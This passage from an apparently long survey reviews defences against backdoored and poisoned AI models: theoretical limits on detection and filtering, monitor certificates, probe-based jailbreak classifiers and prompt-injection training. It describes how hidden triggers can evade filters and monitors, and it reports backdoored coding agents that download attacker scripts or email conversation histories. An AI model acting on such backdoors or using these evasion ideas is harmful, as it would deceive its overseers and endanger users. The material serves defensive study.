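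These theorems rule out a scanner that can certify any model as clean. They do not show that existing scanners must fail against ordinary poisoning, because someone who only contributes training data cannot choose the model's random numbers or add a signature check. A customer who needs only computing power from the trainer can block the random-number attack by supplying the numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them, but this does not help a customer who relies on the trainer to design the training procedure.

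### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that works whether or not a model has a backdoor. It replaces the suspect model's answer with one that would have been nearly the same if the model had been clean. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount for each square metre. An attacker submits a triggered input $x^*$. The defender never shows it to the suspect model $f$. Instead, the defender chooses two random inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, on the same side of it and at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. The model's answers to these inputs determine a line, which the defender extends to $x^*$:

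$$y^*=\frac{r_2\,f(x_1)-r_1\,f(x_2)}{r_2-r_1}$$

If the distances are 4 and 5 and the model's answers are 18 and 20, the result is $5\times18-4\times20=10$. The backdoor might have produced 500 at $x^*$, but the defender does not query the model there. The defender chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$ so that each, taken alone, is a typical input. The model must answer nearly all typical inputs correctly, or it would fail an ordinary accuracy test. The defender repeats the process with new points and takes the median of the results, so a few corrupted answers have little effect.

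The main drawback is that small errors grow. If the model's answers were 18.1 and 19.9, the result would be 10.9, so two errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.9. For an input with $n$ variables, the theorem guarantees a final error of at most $\delta$ only if the suspect model is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 variables, that is 1/20,000 of the final tolerance. An attacker can also choose where the answer falls within the tolerance. A refined version removes this bias using some clean examples, if the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

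The method extends to polynomials of degree $d$ in $n$ variables, for which the defender needs $d+1$ points on each line. The errors can then grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. For 100 variables and degree 3, this is more than 700 million, even without the constants in the theorem.

A third method builds a complete clean model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of selected inputs are "yes". The method requires that no parity in the true function has a very small weight, which holds for shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to list the parities that matter, then estimates their weights from clean data alone. A backdoor that affects few inputs cannot remove a true parity from the list.

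All three methods only need to query the model, so an external layer can neutralise a backdoor in the weights even when no test can detect it. Like SCALE-UP, they use the suspect model's own answers, but they never query it on altered copies of the triggered input. An attacker can prepare the model for such copies, which is a weakness of both SCALE-UP and averaging answers over slightly noisy copies of an input. To defeat the methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, an attacker would have to corrupt a noticeable share of typical inputs, which would lower clean accuracy.

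The guarantees depend on the correct answers having a particular mathematical form and on the inputs being uniformly distributed. Photographs of traffic signs are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that their labels are a simple enough function of the pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

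### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender who can read the model. The attacker first chooses a clean model and a distribution of inputs. A single input, the trigger, is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces the clean model with a backdoored one that answers the trigger differently and changes the answers to at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

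With unlimited computing time, the best chance of success that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The number $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which models of this kind can assign every possible combination of two labels. It measures how flexible the models are. A backdoor is easier to catch if it affects fewer inputs, because an inflexible model has to become unusual to make such a narrow exception.

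In this defence, the defender has the suspect model label a small random sample, trains a new model on those labels, and repeats this many times. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so most of the new models learn the clean behaviour. If they disagree with the suspect model about the input being checked, the defender rejects that input. The method resembles partition voting but needs no access to the original training data.

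The constants in the proof give a failure rate of about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this is 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the formula gives 150%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Large neural networks are so flexible that the theorem would protect them only against extremely rare triggers.

The retraining defence can take an impractically long time in general, but it is fast for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that attackers can obfuscate programs. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that a reader cannot tell how it produces its answers. Under these assumptions, a defender with both the complete model and the triggered input could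 still do little better than guess.

Decision trees show that access to the model's structure can help a defender. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a "leaf". If the inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches any given leaf that is 20 questions deep. If a backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion, each affected input must take a path of at least 20 questions in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs take a path that long. The defender can therefore reject inputs that take unusually long paths, without retraining anything or running the tree on other inputs.

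A neural network has no obvious equivalent of path length. The random trigger is also a strong restriction, since real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues point out that without this restriction, the clean and backdoored models can be mirror images of each other, and the defender could not tell which is which. The linear method above lets the attacker choose the trigger but restricts what the correct answers can be. Neither proof covers an attacker who can choose the trigger for a model as general as a modern neural network.

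### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on external filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, where no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

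The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only through a long series of steps. The standard example asks for

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver who does not know the primes has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and more computers do not speed this up. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut. In the theorem, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow an instruction hidden behind it. The filter does not, and cannot even tell that there is an instruction.

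The theorem therefore does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, because its owner could use it in place of the untrusted model. This is not always true, because a general model may be able to check a specialist that it could not replace, as CLIP did for the tissue classifier. An operator may also be willing to use more computing time for checking than for answering when mistakes would have serious consequences.

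Two further theorems show that no efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model, can recognise an attacker's harmful prompts. The first assumes that one-way functions exist and that the model shares a secret key with the attacker. The second assumes that public-key encryption exists and that the model holds a secret key while the attacker uses the matching public key, which the filter also knows.

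Ball and colleagues write about harmful requests, but their theorems apply most directly to backdoors. The models in their proofs behave normally on innocent prompts and do something else when a prompt contains a hidden instruction. A malicious supplier might build such a model, but an honest developer would have no reason to. The warning about weak guards is still reasonable, because an honest but capable model could understand a disguised request that a small guard misses. The proofs do not show how often this happens, or that someone could create a backdoored model of this kind by poisoning its training data.

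Output filters face a separate limit. Ball and colleagues prove that for any harmless model, there is another whose outputs look the same to every efficient filter but are harmful according to some measure of harm. The proof again uses a time-lock puzzle to hide the harm, but this time it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The result matters for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan. It does not apply when harm is easy to recognise, so it does not limit a guard that blocks open encouragement of violence, or PRISM when it compares a stop sign with the label "speed limit".

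Another theorem shows that a hidden instruction can survive an input purifier's changes if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive them too. A purifier that makes only light edits may therefore fail. The theorem does not cover purifiers that rewrite the input more heavily than the watermark can withstand.

A permission check like Leong's avoids the problem because it applies a fixed rule and does not have to distinguish malicious requests from innocent ones. But it also blocks legitimate requests that break the rule.

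Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgement and that external filters are not enough for safety. Their theorems support the claim about filters for models built to defeat them. They do not show that defences inside the model would work. An attacker who builds the model also builds its internal judgement, and the obfuscation result of Christiano and colleagues shows that inspecting the model can fail too.

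### Whether an attack stays in one layer

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the surrounding ecosystem and governance. According to its "nontransferability theorem", a control in one layer has "zero detection power" against an attack localised in another.

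This is correct if the attack changes nothing that the control can observe. The control then raises an alarm equally often with and without the attack:

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})=\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no attack})$$

A dormant backdoor exists in the weights, but the model's outputs are the same as a clean model's, so a monitor on the agent's tools has nothing to detect.

A backdoor affects the model's outputs once the trigger appears. A permission check in the tool layer could block the download that Hu and colleagues' compromised agents requested, and PRISM detected most attacks in its tests using only the image and the label. A monitor has some chance of detecting even a slight bias in an assistant's recommendations, although it needs many answers to do so.

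For backdoors, the claim is therefore true only if "localised" means that an attack has no visible effects in other layers, which makes it true almost by definition. It gives no reason to expect external layers to miss an active backdoor. Chu also writes that input and output filtering is enough for a language model without memory or tools, but the theorems of Ball and colleagues contradict this as a general rule.

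### Certifying a structure instead of detecting a backdoor

In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) accept that a recipient may be unable to detect a backdoor in an adapter's weights. They propose that the publisher build the adapter in a way that excludes one kind of backdoor, then prove that it was built that way.

If a monitor reads a model's activations only through a fixed matrix $M$, it cannot detect any change $\delta$ for which $M\delta=0$, whatever calculations follow. An adapter can still respond to such a change. For example, suppose the activations consist of three numbers and the monitor reads only the first two. The monitor cannot detect the change $\delta=(0,0,5)$, but the output of an adapter that reads the activations with the weights $(2,-1,3)$ changes by $3\times5=15$.

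A LoRA adapter changes the model by the product $BA$, where $A$ reads the activations and $B$ writes the result. ServeGuard requires that

$$A=CM$$

for some matrix $C$, which means that the adapter reads only what the monitor reads. Any invisible change then has no effect through the adapter, because $BA\delta=BCM\delta=0$. In the example, the weights $(2,-1,0)$ satisfy the condition and $(2,-1,3)$ do not. The publisher supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that the condition holds without revealing $A$ or $C$.

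In GPT-2, an older language model, a monitor on one attention head misses 640 of the 768 dimensions. An honest adapter had 88% of its strength in those dimensions and a random one had 91%, so this share does not identify a malicious adapter. Weights can still help detect some backdoors. In the same study, a detector trained on labelled adapters reached an AUROC of 0.96 against obvious backdoors, but only 0.65 against stealthy ones.

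To test the certificate, Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that used the hidden channel to strongly promote one chosen word without any visible change in the monitor. The check rejected the adapter, and confining it to the monitored dimensions removed the effect. On a model with 500 million parameters, benign adapters confined in the same way kept 98% to 99% of the benefit of training, even when the monitor covered only a quarter of the dimensions.

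ServeGuard proves a relation between an adapter and a monitor, not the absence of every backdoor, so its claim is consistent with the undetectability theorems. A trigger that uses monitored dimensions can still satisfy $A=CM$, and the monitor must then recognise the trigger. The operator also has to run the monitor named in the certificate. The base model may also respond to changes hidden from the monitor, and the certificate does not remove that response. With a quarter of the dimensions visible, a monitor designed around the base model's strongest responses reduced this response to zero, while a randomly chosen monitor left 89% of it.

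ServeGuard's guarantee also covers only the value path, the part of attention that determines what information a layer passes on. It does not cover the MLPs, where Li and Kim located the backdoor in their compromised Llama 2 model.

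## Costs, upkeep and combining the two approaches

None of these methods rules out every backdoor in a large model, so operators must also weigh what each defence costs. The table compares the main types of defence, with figures from the studies described earlier where available.

| Defence | Who can install it | Effect on ordinary use | Cost per input | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
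| Screening training data | Whoever trains the model | Loses some clean examples | None | Screen any new data |
| Repairing weights | Whoever holds the weights, usually with some clean data | Varies; 17.6% in mathematics for Li and Kim's smaller model, against 23.0% for an unattacked one | None | Repeat the repair |
| Scanning weights | Whoever holds the weights | None, unless a false alarm rules out a good model | None | Repeat the scan |
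| Monitoring activations | Whoever runs the model | 0.7% false alarms for MechAudit | Very small | Recalibrate |
| Purifying inputs | Anyone who controls the input | Accuracy falls by about 3 to 7 points on classifiers for SemPurify | Rebuilding each image | Usually nothing |
| Auditing with a second model | Any customer | From a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 4.7 for PRISM | 12.5 milliseconds for PRISM | Little; PRISM keeps adapting |
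| Guard model | Whoever runs the application | Refuses some harmless requests | A pass through another model | Usually nothing |
| Permission check | Whoever controls the agent's tools | Refuses legitimate actions that break a rule | 1.3 microseconds for Louck's monitor | Nothing, unless the tools change |

A repair takes the same amount of computation however many people use the model, while the computation needed for run-time checks grows with traffic. For an image classifier, these checks add little. At 12.5 milliseconds per image, PRISM needs about three and a half hours on one graphics processor to check a million images. Checking a language model takes more computation because a guard or reference model has to process long texts.

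Microsoft's February 2026 weight scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them, and AI News notes that a buyer's main option after a positive result is to discard the model. According to The Hacker News, the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so a negative result is less reassuring about backdoors with varied responses.

External layers need less attention than in-model defences after a model update, but their developers still have to respond to new attacks. A customer may not know an update has happened. Zhou and colleagues found that only 13.3% of the 120 studies they reviewed dealt with accountability, availability and cost, or whether a provider runs the model it sold. They also found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks, so most published cost figures come from laboratory tests.

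### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose that a traffic-sign service receives a million images and 1 in 10,000 carries a trigger. PRISM caught 96.3% of successful attacks on traffic signs and rejected 6.8% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. If every trigger would otherwise succeed and the classifier labels every clean image correctly, PRISM flags about 96 of the 100 triggered images and 68,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged image carries a trigger is

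$$\frac{0.963\times0.0001}{0.963\times0.0001+0.068\times0.9999}\approx0.0014$$

or about 1 in 700. Half of the flags would be correct only if about 1 image in 15 carried a trigger.

If every flagged image were refused, 68,000 legitimate images would get no answer. At the price and speed of CodeTracer, the tool that traces insecure code to its training data, investigating those 68,000 flags one after another would cost about $23,000 and take 37 days.

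PRISM avoids refusals by substituting the auditor's label. This works well when the auditor is good at the task, as on CIFAR-10, where overall accuracy rose despite the false alarms.

On traffic signs, the auditor is less reliable and accuracy falls by 4.7 points, which adds about 47,000 wrong labels per million images. If PRISM stops 96 attacks in the same million images, it reduces total harm only if a successful attack does more than about 490 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A wrong label can also be worse than a refusal, because the user gets no warning.

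A weak auditor is better used to choose which images need a more careful check. If a second check had the same error rates as PRISM and made independent mistakes, applying it only to the flagged images would leave about 93 detected attacks and 4,600 false alarms. If the two checks tended to make the same mistakes, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

### Combining internal probes with separate classifiers

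Anthropic uses this kind of staged check to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They designed and tested it against jailbreaks, not backdoors.

The earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for the model's answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. An attacker could also make the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that read it without the prompt. The newer classifiers therefore read each answer together with its prompt.

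Checking every exchange this way required 50% more computation than Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older system. To reduce this, they added a linear probe that monitors the protected model's activations as it generates text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

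The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which the team built by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. A confident classifier can therefore overrule a mildly suspicious probe.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, close to PRISM's 6.8% false-alarm rate on traffic signs. But the complete system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025. A false alarm from the probe usually uses some computing time and does not affect the user.

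The table compares the versions the team tested. The amount of computation is relative to the team's version of the older system. Serious vulnerabilities are jailbreaks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
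| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the older system added 23% to the cost of running Claude, the new one would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the team also changed the classifiers and the protected model.

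The refusal rate fell by about a third in this table, less than in the comparison with the 2025 paper, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. The gain in security is also uncertain, and much less well established than the saving in computation. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

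The probe and the separate classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining them also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, and cost less to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

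This order of checks would be risky if the protected model had a backdoor, because the probe relies on that model's activations and its result determines whether an exchange goes to the separate classifier. An attacker who trained the model to produce activations that look normal to the probe could keep triggered exchanges from reaching the classifier. An operator could also send a random 5% of exchanges to the classifier. This sample would probably include at least one of 60 triggered exchanges, but any given one would have a 95% chance of being missed. To stop a rare attack on its first use, the operator would have to run the classifier on every exchange, which would cost much more.

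### Faster guards and more robust models

Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a message or web page. A guard model normally reads the text and then writes a verdict. ESLD stops the guard partway through its layers and applies a linear classifier (a probe) to the guard's internal state instead of the protected model's.

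Across four guards, this made checks more than three times as fast on average and raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. The speed matters for agents that check text at every step. For example, 40 checks of 0.3 seconds each add 12 seconds to a task, and making them three times as fast cuts that to 4 seconds.

Narendra trained each probe on 1,500 attacks and 1,500 harmless texts, then tested it on texts from other sources. The guards used their original settings, and their developers had not necessarily trained them to recognise prompt injection. Part of the gain may therefore come from training the probes on this task, not just from reading the guards' internal states. A new version of a guard would need a new probe, but fitting one takes only seconds once the operator has recorded the guard's internal states.

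ESLD does not read the protected model's activations, so an attacker who compromises that model cannot use its weights to mislead the probe. But Narendra did not test backdoors, and a compromised guard could still mislead the probe.

Developers can also train the protected model to resist prompt injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, start from the idea that a secure model should respond to a text containing a planted instruction as the original model would respond without it:

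$$\pi_{\text{secure}}(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})=\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of response $y$. The training examples supply both versions of each text, so the developer can calculate this target without already having a secure model. An earlier method kept the new model close to the original model's response to the injected text, which preserved some of the behaviour the method was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues also trained their model on strong attacks that another model had refined over many attempts.

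With 800 attempts at each agent task, attackers succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 78.8% against the earlier Meta-SecAlign model. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability in nine other tests. This is strong evidence that training can make a model more secure without adding a check to every request.

Persistent attackers still succeeded on about 1 task in 11, so an agent that can transfer money or delete files needs a permission check even if its model is much more robust than before. The method also assumes that the original model behaves well on clean text. If the original has a backdoor, its response to the trigger counts as correct during training, so the new model isn't trained to unlearn it.

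### What each layer would catch in a coding agent

Coding agents are a useful test of how the two kinds of defence work together, because they can run commands as well as write text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause these agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that changes fewer than ten neurons and needs no poisoned data.

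TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one Lazarus demonstration in which an agent with an 8-billion-parameter model had to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but then a connection error activated the backdoor, and the agent downloaded and ran an external script. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not observed attackers using the technique.

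A poisoned dataset and an edited checkpoint can produce the same harmful command but leave different evidence. The assessments in this table are based on how the defences work, not on testing them all on one agent.

| Defence | Backdoor learned from poisoned data | Backdoor edited into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Possible, if the examples look suspicious | No, because the data is clean |
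| Scanning for leaked triggers | Possible, if the model memorised the examples | Unlikely |
| Comparing weights with the original | Unlikely | Likely, if the original is available |
| Guard on the agent's commands | Possible | Possible |
| Permission check on downloads | Yes, if the server is not approved | Yes, if the server is not approved |

Data screening doesn't help a company that downloads a finished checkpoint. Even a developer who has the dataset may miss poison written in ordinary prose, like the kind Hu and colleagues used.

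The two weight scans miss nearly opposite kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's February scanner looks for memorised poisoned examples, and Lazarus leaves none. Comparing the weights with the original model's should work better on Lazarus because, according to Help Net Security, the implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes across many. A backdoor learned from poisoned data can look more like ordinary fine-tuning, especially if it is spread over many layers, as in Li and Kim's Llama 2 model.

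Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents can notice suspicious edits when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for such audits. He adds that an attacker could design an edit to evade the scanner. These are serious gaps if a company wants to scan thousands of models. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, principal researcher at Microsoft, says that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

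A guard that read only the prompts would probably miss the Lazarus attack, because connection errors are normal. A guard that read the agent's commands would have a better chance, but developers often download and run legitimate installation scripts. The guard would need to see the whole exchange to notice that the command did not help with the repair, and it would have to block the command before it ran.

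A permission check could stop the download without recognising the trigger or finding the backdoor. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Similar limits would help against MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input. In one test described by Help Net Security, the compromised model tried to email the conversation history in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens. A rule restricting email recipients could block the message even though the text that activated the backdoor was harmless.

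These restrictions make an agent less useful. Many coding tasks require software from public sites, and an attacker could place a malicious package on a site that the operator has approved. Human approval can also fail, because a person who sees hundreds of harmless requests for every malicious one may start approving requests without reading them.

A permission check also leaves the backdoor in place, so after an unexplained download the operator should take the agent offline and examine its model. If the operator suspects poisoned data, a tool such as CodeTracer could look for the source. Help Net Security reports that CodeTracer remained accurate in a collection of eight million harmless files, and that its miss rate stayed at a few per cent in two attacks designed to mislead it. Tracing would find nothing if someone had edited the weights, so the operator would also need to compare them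 with a trusted copy.

Microsoft is preparing several of these checks for Foundry, its platform for AI models. They include verifying a model's origin, restricting who can publish models, analysing weights automatically and signing models cryptographically, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Like a hash of the weights, a signature would not reveal changes that an attacker made before the publisher signed the model.

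### Official guidance

Government guidance generally recommends several of these measures but does not settle whether a defence should sit inside or outside the model. The US standards agency NIST published AI 100-2, a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning, in 2025. Its methods for reducing poisoning include cleaning training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting trained models, and it discusses their limits. In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to secure AI data by tracking where it comes from, verifying that nobody has altered it and using digital signatures to authenticate changes.

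Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. Under amendments made in 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

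Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none adequately protects customers against a provider that serves a different model from the one they agreed to buy.
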